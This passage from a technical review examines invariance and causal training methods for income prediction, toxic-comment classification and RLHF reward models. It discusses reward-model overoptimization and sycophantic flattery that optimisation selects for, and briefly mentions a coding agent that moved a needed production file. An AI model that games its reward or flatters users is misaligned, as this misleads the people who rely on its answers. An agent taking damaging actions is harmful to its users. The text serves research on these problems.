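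Features that are neither causes nor effects helped too. Accuracy in predicting income fell when Nastl and Hardt removed marital status or employer-provided insurance from the features. They also tried 500 random subsets on each of 14 tasks, and almost none significantly beat the full set.

The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. The winning subsets all lacked the feature recording which skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether the student answers correctly. But the mix of skills differed a lot between schools, so the training data may have had too few examples of the skills tested in the new schools for the feature to help much.

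### Letting an algorithm find the causes

People may be bad at judging which features are causal, so Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that look for stable relations in the data. IRM, V-REx and three related methods need at least two training environments with enough data, which only eight of the tasks had. None of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks. They usually scored between those models and standard models trained on the causal features alone.

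Invariant causal prediction, which tests every subset of features for stability, could run on six tasks. In four, it found no subset whose relation to the outcome was the same in all the training environments. In the voting task, it identified no causes. For unemployment, it identified two: whether the person had worked in the last week and how they were related to the head of the household. Nastl and Hardt class the first as an effect of unemployment and the second as neither cause nor effect.

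The four rejections are direct evidence that the method's assumptions fail in this kind of data, though they don't show how badly. The income test used about 121,000 people, enough to detect regional differences that are too small to matter for prediction.

Reddy and colleagues reported a much worse result for IRM in a 2026 paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They tuned each method on five tasks, choosing among 100 combinations of settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The table gives accuracy in the new environment, averaged over five runs.

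| Task | Neural network | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 61.8% | 50.9% |
| Food stamps | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| Diabetes | 83.2% | 43.5% |
| Income | 81.5% | 60.2% |
| Unemployment | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Average | 80.9% | 65.5% |

IRM seems to have learned almost nothing on these tasks, so the 15-point gap is less damning than it looks. On food stamps, income and unemployment, its accuracy was identical in all five runs and close to what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. The diabetes figure fits the same explanation. In the new groups, always answering "no diabetes" is right about 82.5% of the time, and always answering "diabetes" is right 17.5% of the time. If two runs did the first and three did the second, their average accuracy would be 43.5%, with almost exactly the spread that Reddy and colleagues report.

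If no feature has a stable relation to the outcome, only a predictor that ignores all the features satisfies IRM's constraint, which could explain this result without any error in the experiment. But IRM with a very small penalty is nearly the same as ordinary training, so a good search over settings should have found something better. By Nastl and Hardt's count, the diabetes data also have only one usable training environment, so IRM has no other environment to compare it with. Their own results, in which IRM was mediocre but not useless, are a better guide to how it performs on such data.

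### Why the guarantee survives

None of this contradicts the theorem that a causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs. The first assumption is that the data include all the direct causes of the outcome.

A missing cause can mislead a model here just as the unseen weather did with ice cream. In an invented example, 80% of people in professional jobs and 20% of everyone else earn above some threshold, in every region. The data record where people were born but not their jobs. Among locally born people, 30% have professional jobs in the training region and 60% in a new one. The share earning above the threshold is then

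- 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% in the training region
- 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% in the new region

A model that knows only the place of birth will predict low earnings for all of them. It will be right 62% of the time in the training region and 44% in the new one, although the rule linking jobs to earnings hasn't changed. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, write the general relation as

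P(y | x) = Σ over z of P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where x is what the data record, y is the outcome and z is the hidden cause. The second factor can be the same everywhere while the first one changes.

Now suppose the data also record insurance through an employer, which 90% of professionals and 30% of others have. Insurance is a clue to the missing cause, though it doesn't itself cause high earnings. A model that predicts high earnings for insured people is right 66% of the time in the training region and 69% in the new one. A feature that isn't a cause can make predictions more robust in this way, which may be why employer insurance helped in the real income task.

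The theorem also concerns the worst case, and these shifts were often far from it. Reddy and colleagues' neural network lost only about 1.5 points on income when applied to New England. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, where they knew the true causes, using all the features was best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal ones.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the mechanism is the same everywhere, and social mechanisms often aren't. Reddy and colleagues point out that US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so identical households can qualify in one state and not in another. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They remark that social scientists generally see no reason to expect causal relations to be universal.

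Changing social rules can't be the whole explanation, though. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compared ten training methods on predicting air temperature and the power used by cargo ships, where the laws of physics are the same in every environment. None clearly beat ordinary training. In climates missing from the training data, the average temperature error was 1.741°C for ordinary training and 1.737°C for IRM. Even when the mechanism is stable, invariance training has no advantage if ordinary training already works under the shift, or if the data leave out important causes.

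### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, defend causal theory by questioning which features were labelled causal. They took the three tasks on which causal features had fallen furthest behind and measured how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between environments. The relation changed most for several of the features labelled causal. It changed a lot for place of birth and race in the income data, and for age and difficulties with seeing or thinking in the public health insurance data. It hardly changed for many of the non-causal features.

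They conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified the features or the data leave out some causes. Either way, the study didn't test the theory. It is also no surprise that a model with more stable features did better.

The measurements alone don't show that anyone misclassified a feature. In the invented example, the share of locally born people with high earnings rose from 38% to 56% because the mix of jobs changed. Place of birth could be a cause of earnings and still look unstable when considered alone. The theory guarantees stability only for the full set of direct causes together.

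Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case in which causal features win, using the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, a and b are fixed weights, and the noise has variance 1. In training s is 1. If x and r are independent and b·r also has variance 1, a model using everything has an average squared error of 1 and a model using only x has an error of 2. When s changes to −1 in the test, the first model's error rises to 5 while the second's stays at 2.

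This is the same reversed correlation as in the friendly forum example, and Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the danger. The equation is also an odd illustration of causal theory, because if it is read as a structural causal model, r is a cause of y and changing s changes the mechanism itself.

The reply successfully defends the theorem, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to use causal features in practice. If the features were misclassified, careful researchers with access to the medical and social science literature couldn't identify the causes of well-studied outcomes such as income. If causes are missing, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Either way, an assumption behind the method fails on ordinary social data.

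Machlanski and colleagues criticise the study for not checking the features' stability before using them. But the shifts they cite are between the training environments and the new one, and a developer can't measure those shifts in advance. Using only the training environments, invariant causal prediction found no stable features on four of the six tasks.

Their argument does support keeping any feature with a stable relation to the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. But developers who accept this give up the hope that they can use knowledge of the causes to identify in advance which features will keep predicting the outcome.

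### Learning what differs between environments

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden causes that affect both the features and the outcome and that differ between environments. They argue, more radically, that under these conditions a model should learn how the relations between features and outcome differ from one environment to the next.

Suppose that in every region, an extra hour of work a week goes with $500 more income a year. In one region, people work 35 hours on average and earn $60,000. In another, where wages are lower, they work 45 hours and earn $40,000. If both regions have the same number of people, and hours vary within each by a standard deviation of 5, the best-fit line through the pooled data falls by $750 for every extra hour. A model trained on hours alone would predict lower incomes for people who work more. Adding each region's average hours as a feature recovers the $500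 increase per hour, because the average is a proxy for the unrecorded wage level.

In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM and V-REx got the direction wrong, as ordinary training did. Giving the model summary statistics for each environment corrected the direction, and adding a feature that reflected the hidden cause improved predictions further.

The simulation is more convincing than the theory around it. Their main theorem implies that features are as informative about the outcome within environments as they are in the pooled data, which can't be true in general. If region almost completely determined both hours and income, hours would predict income well in the pooled data but hardly at all within a region. Their estimates of the shift in the relation between features and outcome are also unreliable. For seven of the eight datasets they are between about 1.9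 and 2.1, but this measure can't exceed 1 for a yes-or-no outcome.

For a moderation system, the advice would be to record more about each forum, such as its topic, its rules and how its members usually talk. That would help only if the training forums varied enough to show how the meaning of a threat depends on those facts.

### When a prediction changes the treatment

Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, as happened when the coding agent moved a needed file out of "production". Nastl and Hardt describe a 1990s project to find pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. In the hospital records, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. A model trained on those records could recommend sending them home, where they would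 not get that treatment.

A model could therefore be accurate in every hospital in the training data and still be dangerous to use. Adding data from more hospitals with the same admission policy wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would an invariance penalty, because asthma would predict survival in all of them. A developer would need to know that treatment explains the low death rate. The 16 tasks can't show whether causal knowledge helps in such cases, because they test predictions about people whose treatment the model never changes.

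## Invariance methods on toxic-comment classification

Invariance training on comments has to find stable cues in the text itself, unlike training on records about people. Adragna and colleagues tested whether IRM could do this for toxic comments. They believed their study was the first to apply such methods to judging toxicity fairly.

### A reversed correlation in real comments

The experiments used Civil Comments, a set of about two million news-site comments rated for toxicity. For about 450,000 of these, annotators also recorded which groups each comment was about. The annotators called 28% of the comments about Black people toxic, compared with 11% of all comments.

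Adragna and colleagues chose which comments to include so that this correlation was stronger in training and reversed in the test. As in the forum example, whether a comment mentioned the group matched its toxicity label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test. In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about the group. They did this separately for four groups. A pretrained language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, from which a linear classifier learned to predict toxicity. They chose a simple classifier partly because they expected IRM to help it more than a powerful one.

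The table gives results for ordinary training, then for IRM. The error gap measures how much a classifier's error rates differ between comments about the group and other comments. It is the average of the difference in false alarm rates and the difference in the rates of missed toxic comments.

| Group | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test | Error gap in the test (points) |
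|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% → 80.6% | 48.2% → 58.1% | 49.6 → 29.8 |
| Muslims | 84.7% → 81.1% | 48.6% → 57.0% | 48.8 → 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% → 78.7% | 55.7% → 60.5% | 38.2 → 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0% → 80.3% | 63.0% → 62.5% | 26.9 → 25.0 |

IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in the test environment for three groups and about equal for the fourth. But its 58.1% accuracy on comments mentioning Black people is only eight points better than the 50% expected from guessing. To estimate how well a classifier could do if it ignored the mention, Adragna and colleagues trained one on comments that mention no group, and it was 80.3% accurate. By that standard, IRM recovered just under a third of the accuracy that ordinary training had lost. It was also almost five points less accurate than ordinary training in the training environments. A developer who cared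 only about average accuracy would prefer IRM if at least a third of future comments came from environments like the test one.

Even this gain depended on access to the test environment, which a developer wouldn't have. Adragna and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them partly by accuracy in that environment. On the coloured digits, IRM's lead nearly disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings without that access.

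The smaller error gaps indicate better fairness, but the study's second measure is misleading here. It compares how often a classifier flags comments about a group with how often it flags other comments. For comments about Black people, IRM reduced the difference from 10.3 to 2.4 points. But in the test environment, only 10% of comments about the group are toxic, compared with 90% of the others, so a perfect classifier would have a difference of 80 points.

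A further experiment supports the idea that IRM relied less on the mention of the group. Adragna and colleagues gave the classifiers an extra input stating whether each comment was about the group. Test accuracy then fell by 8 to 16 points for ordinary training and by about 2 to 6 points for IRM. When the group was neurodiverse people, IRM now reached 56.8% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for ordinary training. IRM probably hadn't helped with this group before because the mention was hard to detect in the text, so ordinary training hadn't relied on it much either.

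### Comment length

To find out what IRM used instead, Adragna and colleagues represented comments by word vectors, lists of numbers that capture the meanings of individual words. In one version they added up the vectors of all the words in a comment, and in the other they averaged them. The two results differ only in size, and only the sum carries information about length, because it tends to be larger for longer comments. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, with the mention again supplied as an extra input.

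| Representation | Ordinary training, training environments | IRM, training environments | Ordinary training, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

Without comment length, ordinary training scored almost exactly the 85% in training and 10% in the test that a model using only the mention would score. IRM did no better than guessing even in training, perhaps because there was no stable feature for it to use. Adragna and colleagues conclude that the stable feature in their main experiment was probably comment length.

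Length doesn't make a comment toxic, since an insult remains toxic when polite sentences are added. It would also be a poor predictor of toxicity on a platform that limits comment length, such as Twitter. IRM couldn't detect this because the two training environments came from the same collection and differed only in how often toxic and harmless comments mentioned the group, so any feature unrelated to the mention would have looked stable. IRM would have needed an environment in which length had a different relationship to toxicity.

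The evidence for length isn't conclusive, because averaging also makes all the input values much smaller. A classifier needs larger weights to use smaller values, and the researchers penalised large weights. An average of word vectors should still reflect whether a comment is full of insults, so IRM's fall to 50% may partly be a problem with training.

### Balancing the groups

*WILDS* (2020) uses the 450,000 comments with their natural mix of labels and mentions. It groups comments by which of eight identities they mention and whether they are toxic, giving 16 overlapping groups, and reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model performs worst. The test comments come from different articles than the training comments, but every test group also appears in training. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model performs poorly on some groups, not how it performs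 on an unfamiliar forum.

All results below come from DistilBERT, the small pretrained model that Grunenwald and colleagues also used. The Group DRO method gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
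| Equal numbers by toxicity and mention of Black people | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| The same, with CORAL's penalty | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| The same, with IRM's penalty | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO, by toxicity and mention of Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Balancing the training data accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Toxic comments are a minority in the data, and ordinary training misses many of them. Training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points. IRM's penalty added 0.1 points to the balancing method it was combined with. Group DRO scored 0.8 points higher than the simplest form of balancing, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

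This was a poor test of IRM, however, because each environment contained either only toxic comments or only harmless ones. The benchmark's builders used four environments, one for each combination of toxicity and mention of Black people. The best classifier calls everything toxic in the toxic environments and everything harmless in the others, so a classifier can be the best in both kinds only if it makes no mistakes, whichever cues it uses. IRM's constraint therefore couldn't help distinguish a spurious cue from a stable one, and the search over settings chose the smallest penalty available. Environments such as different news sites, each with both kinds of comment, would have been closer to what IRM was designed for.

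Balancing also left a bias in place. A model trained with group DRO on the toxicity label alone wrongly flagged 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people, but only 7% of those that mention Christians. It missed 20% of toxic comments that mention Black people and 31% of those that mention Christians. A model that treats a mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity would make errors like these. *WILDS* cautions that some groups may be harder to judge, for instance because annotators disagree more about them.

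One method related to invariance did better. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced Fish, which favours model updates that reduce error in several environments at once. Its worst-group accuracy was 4 points above the benchmark's best earlier result, and its average accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training. Fish draws comments from five groups at a time, which also changes the balance of the training data, so some of its lead may have the same source as the gains in the table. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses the benchmark, but it compares ordinary training with group DRO and similar methods, not with IRM.

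### Partial invariance

All these experiments apply one labelling rule everywhere. If the rule differs between communities, IRM may discard useful cues, as it would discard threats if the war-game forum were added to forums A and B. In *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021) raise the same concern about hate speech in ethnic communities' forums, where some expressions matter only within one community. They propose grouping similar environments and applying IRM separately within each group.

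In the forum example, A and B would form one group, in which IRM would keep threats as a feature and still discard mentions of the minority group. War-game forums would form a second group with its own classifier, and IRM would need at least two such forums to compare.

A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023), considers an equation like the one Machlanski and colleagues simulated, in which one feature's effect changes sign between environments. IRM drops that feature, which gives an average squared error of 2 with the same variances as before. Grouping the environments by sign and keeping the feature lowers the error to 1, but putting a new environment in the wrong group raises it to 5. Partial invariance therefore has a lower average error than IRM only if the developer picks the right group more than 75% of the time.

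Finding the groups is difficult too. There are more than 500 million ways to divide 30 forums into two groups, so developers need outside information, such as the forums' written rules or the dates of the posts. The 2023 paper uses dates in two experiments. In one, linear models were trained to predict the prices of houses built before 1970, then tested on newer ones.

| Training method | Houses used in training | Average error | Error in the worst decade |
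|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| Ordinary training | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Partial invariance | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

Most of the improvement in average error came from leaving out the oldest houses, which helped ordinary training almost as much. Partial invariance had a clearer advantage in the worst decade. The gains on text were small. In labelling technical terms in scientific papers from later years, accuracy was 80.0% for ordinary training, 79.5% for IRM and 81.2% for the best version of partial invariance, which used all the data but applied the penalty only to the more recent years. Neither paper tests the idea on toxic comments. According to the 2023 paper, ordinary training would probably beat both kinds of invariance in the paper's simplified theoretical setting, where the model sees only the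 true causes and no spurious features.

### Causal models of hate speech

Several newer methods start from a causal diagram of how people come to write hateful posts. *PEACE* (2023) looks for causal cues that work on every platform. *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (2023) splits a model's representation of a post into a part that depends on the platform, such as which group the post targets, and a part that should be the same across platforms. HateWATCH, from *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (2024), makes the same split without labels for the targeted groups.

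In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2025) go further with CADET, a detector that separates a post into the writer's motive, the target, the style and the influence of the platform, and predicts hate from the motive alone. They trained detectors on explicit hate, such as slurs, and tested them on implicit hate, such as sarcasm and stereotypes. The table gives F1 scores on four datasets. RoBERTa is an ordinary pretrained model, and ShieldGemma is a language model built for moderation.

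| Detector | IsHate | Implicit Hate Corpus | AbuseEval | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| PEACE | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| HateWATCH | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| CADET | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

CADET leads on all four, but the two earlier causal methods do worse than RoBERTa on DynaHate. When Zhao and colleagues trained on implicit hate and tested on explicit hate, CADET's lead over RoBERTa on DynaHate shrank to 0.91 against 0.90. A stricter threshold might have raised RoBERTa's very low score on AbuseEval a good deal. RoBERTa caught every hateful post there, but only 14% of the posts it flagged were hateful, so it was probably flagging nearly everything.

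It isn't clear why CADET works. During training, a penalty is supposed to keep its verdict the same when the style of a post changes, and removing this penalty lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75 in one test. In the paper's equations, however, the verdict depends only on the motive, which stays the same when the style changes. The penalty would then always be zero and removing it would have no effect, so the program must do something different from the equations.

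The tests also leave out mechanism shift, the hardest kind. Each test stays within a single dataset, so the style changes but the annotators' rule doesn't. The paper's own diagram allows for mechanism shift, since the label depends on the platform as well as the motive. Zhao and colleagues didn't include IRM or V-REx in the comparison.

### Moderation over time and across datasets

*HALTT* (2026) notes that earlier studies consistently found that hate-speech classifiers performed much worse on posts from a very different time than their training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models for such drops on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over those years. The paper suggests that models rely on older meanings of words such as "gammon", which used to mean only ham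 but is now also a political insult.

Most of GPT-4o's decline may instead come from a shift in label frequency, since F1 on hateful posts falls when they become rarer, even if a model judges each kind of post as well as before. One of the models never identified a hateful post, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about 50% of the sample in 2017 and 30% in 2022. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. Training for invariance wouldn't have prevented a decline caused by hateful posts becoming rarer.

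Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested a form of invariance directly. In 341 sentences, they replaced a word with a newly coined one of the same meaning, which shouldn't affect whether the sentence is hateful. GPT-4o's classification changed for 9% of the sentences and Perspective API's for 3%. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

Differences between datasets can be much greater than those between years. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), OpenAI's Moderation API scores 61.4 on one test set and 12.1 on another, though the definition of unsafe probably also differs between the sets. *Opir* (2026) cites earlier findings that classifiers trained on social media did substantially worse on conversations between people and chatbots.

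Larger models and more varied data seem to help with such differences. *xList-Hate* (2026) found that small classifiers did well on the dataset they were trained on but were consistently less robust than fine-tuned large language models on other datasets. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained one language model on many hate-speech datasets at once, and the model matched or often beat the best smaller classifiers. Prompting alone may not be enough, since *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites an evaluation on 16 text datasets in which small fine-tuned models did better on most tasks.

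The clearest recent gain from an invariance penalty concerns input format. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases as a conversation, as a record of one agent's actions, and as a record of several agents working together. They trained a small moderation model with a penalty that pulls together its representations of the same case in different formats. A second penalty discourages the model from being more confident than its accuracy across formats justifies.

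On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, the average F1 was 23.6 for the original model, 55.7 after ordinary training on the rewritten cases, and 68.7 when both penalties were added. The rewritten cases therefore account for 32 points of the improvement and the penalties for 13. GPT-5.2, a far larger model, averaged 75.1 without this training. Scores hardly changed on the ordinary prompts and responses that the original model already handled.

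This kind of invariance is easier to learn than the kind IRM looks for, because the developers know which inputs describe the same case and should get the same verdict. They don't have such matched examples for a new insult or an unfamiliar community's norms. Pham and colleagues do not claim that their model is robust to new kinds of harmful content.

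## Invariance methods in reward models and safety training

Unlike a comment classifier, which scores whatever people write, a reward model scores answers from a language model that is being trained to raise that score. The reward model's mistakes therefore affect which answers it has to score next. If it wrongly favours some kind of answer, the language model will learn to produce more of that kind.

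### How optimisation creates a shift

Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly, except that it gives its highest score to any answer that opens by complimenting the user. Only 1% of the language model's answers do this, so a test on ordinary answers would reveal few mistakes. The simplest way to optimise against the reward model is to sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With 10 samples, the chance that the chosen answer opens with a compliment is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%, even though neither model has changed. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it trains the language model to write high-scoring answers more often.

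Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell. When they kept the best of n samples, the gain in gold score followed the formula

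gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance.

This pattern wouldn't arise if each score were the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The real share of any apparent gain would then be Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)), so more optimisation would always help at least a little. If quality had a variance of 3 and noise a variance of 1, three-quarters of the gain would be real. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must come from a different kind of noise or from some other fault. One candidate is a spurious feature, which accompanies quality in ordinary answers but stops doing so once training selects for it.

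This weakens the argument for ordinary training that correlations seldom reverse in practice. Optimisation selects for answers on which the reward model's cues fail, so these answers turn up far more often than they would by chance. But invariance training may not help either, for the same reason that it can miss posters who adapt to a filter. If developers collect all their comparisons before optimising, the reward model may overrate compliments equally in every environment.

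More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If every answer suits every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the limit set by the data by only about 8%. A curve of this shape closely fitted the results of experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

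The proof assumes that each answer's quality is unrelated to any other's, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A reward model that had learned what makes answers good could in principle do better than the limit, and causal methods are meant to produce such a model.

### Invariance to a nuisance

Developers often suspect particular features, such as length, of misleading a reward model. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* states precisely what it would mean to ignore one. Let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if the nuisance had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to the nuisance if

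r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

A reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if an answer would get the same score had its author made the same points in 50 words instead of 100. Nobody can check this on ordinary data, because each answer comes in only one length. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* therefore derives statistical patterns that an invariant model must show if the causal diagram is right. If an unrecorded common cause links a nuisance feature, such as length, to the label, scores should be independent of that feature. If the label causes the text, scores should be independent of the feature among examples with the same label.

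A reward model's scores can be statistically independent of length even if the model is not invariant to length. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half about history, and answers to both are equally likely to be long. A reward model scores long mathematics answers and short history answers 1, and all others 0. Long answers then score 1 half the time, and so do short ones, so the scores are independent of length. Yet switching any answer between long and short would change its score.

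An invariant model can also violate the pattern if the diagram leaves something out. Suppose careful writers make fewer mistakes and write longer answers. If a reward model only counts mistakes, padding an answer wouldn't raise its score, but long answers would still score higher on average. A penalty for violating the pattern would then push the model away from counting mistakes.

### Penalising named nuisances

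Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a training method. The developer names a nuisance and sorts the answers into bins by its value, for instance by length. Training then minimises

−E[log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))] + λ · Σ MMD(scores in one bin, scores in another)

The first term is the usual loss for a reward model, where σ turns a difference in scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer. The second term sums the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ, over all pairs of bins. This "unconditional" version makes scores independent of the nuisance. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but does not guarantee it.

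They tested both the unconditional and the conditional penalty on a phrase associated with sycophancy. In their training data, the words "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. They trained language models against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With a standard reward model, 92.7% of prompts had the phrase in all 50 answers. The share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

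The gap between the two versions is what the causal theory would predict. A perfect reward model would give 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one. Its scores would average 0.8 for answers with the phrase and 0.2 for answers without it, because the phrase occurs mostly in preferred answers. Under the unconditional penalty, this difference would count against the model. Under the conditional penalty it wouldn't, because every preferred answer would score 1 with or without the phrase. However, the user's guess in the prompts was correct, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment therefore shows less reliance on the phrase, but not that the model would contradict a user who was wrong.

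Which version did better depended on the data. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which all the positive reviews mentioned a certain concept, such as food. The table averages the results over three concepts for each source of reviews. Bias is the average size of the model's shift towards or away from a positive label when the concept appears, so lower is better.

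| Reviews | Measure | Standard | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy when the concept appears | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Accuracy when the concept appears | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy when the concept appears | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |
| Amazon shoes | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

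The penalty reduced bias everywhere, but the conditional version lost 16 points of accuracy on the IMDB film reviews, and the unconditional version gained none on the shoe reviews. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. A developer without test data like this would have to choose a version by working out how the nuisance became linked to the label.

The results on discrimination were also mixed. Both versions of the penalty reduced an overall measure of how much age, race and gender affected the model's decisions, from 0.121 to 0.058 for the unconditional version and to 0.084 for the conditional one. But when prompts only hinted at gender, the conditional version increased its effect from 0.181 to 0.264.

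The method also protects only against nuisances that someone has thought of. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In these methods, correcting for length didn't prevent the damage from excessive optimisation and may have made it worse. Perhaps optimisation shifted to another flaw once length was corrected for.

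### Is the nuisance really not a cause?

Calling these methods "causal" raises a difficulty, because they can remove real causes of the label. If annotators prefer an answer because it is long, length is one cause of their label. The causal diagram in Wang and colleagues' paper has an arrow from the nuisance directly to the human preference, and their method removes this cause because the developer thinks it shouldn't count. In a footnote, they define "true" causality as what the user believes to be true. That is a sensible goal for a reward model, but it is a norm the developer supplies, and the data can't reveal it.

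*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the developer records the nuisance, two different values of it can be enough to recover the remaining hidden factors, provided the nuisance influences the hidden variables strongly enough. But the theory treats only factors that are statistically independent of the nuisance as free of bias. If the nuisance is length and complete answers tend to be long, completeness would also count as spurious.

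When the nuisance isn't recorded, the theory relies on differences between annotators. For example, if one annotator cares about accuracy, clarity and length, and another about accuracy, clarity and politeness, the factors they share are accuracy and clarity. Ng and colleagues prove that enough variety among annotators makes the shared factors identifiable, under further assumptions, including that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the factors. This works only if every annotator responds to all the genuine factors and no nuisance sways every annotator. If all the annotators like long answers, the method can't distinguish length from a genuine factor. Nor could it distinguish a prejudice shared by all the annotators of a harm dataset from a genuine factor.

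### Splitting a representation in two

CausalRM, the method introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't need a list of nuisances. A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. CausalRM converts this list into 128 numbers that it calls causal and 512 that it calls non-causal, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. Four other pressures shape the split:

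- A penalty limits how much information the causal part carries, to discourage it from keeping anything the reward doesn't need.
- A similar penalty applies to the non-causal part.
- A second predictor tries to guess the preferred answer from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.
- Both parts together must allow the network to reconstruct the original list, so that neither becomes empty.

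*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports dialogue tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward models were trained on one dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the tests included PKU-SafeRLHF, a different dataset about safety. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods for improving reward models, the second of which limits information without splitting the representation. The last column compares language models trained on the rewards, with Qwen3-Max as the judge. The remaining comparisons were ties.

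| Reward model | Accuracy on harmlessness, familiar data | Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF | CausalRM's wins and losses against it on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.8% | 57.8% | 57.2% and 13.1% |
| GoalRM | 74.7% | 59.3% | 31.6% and 20.6% |
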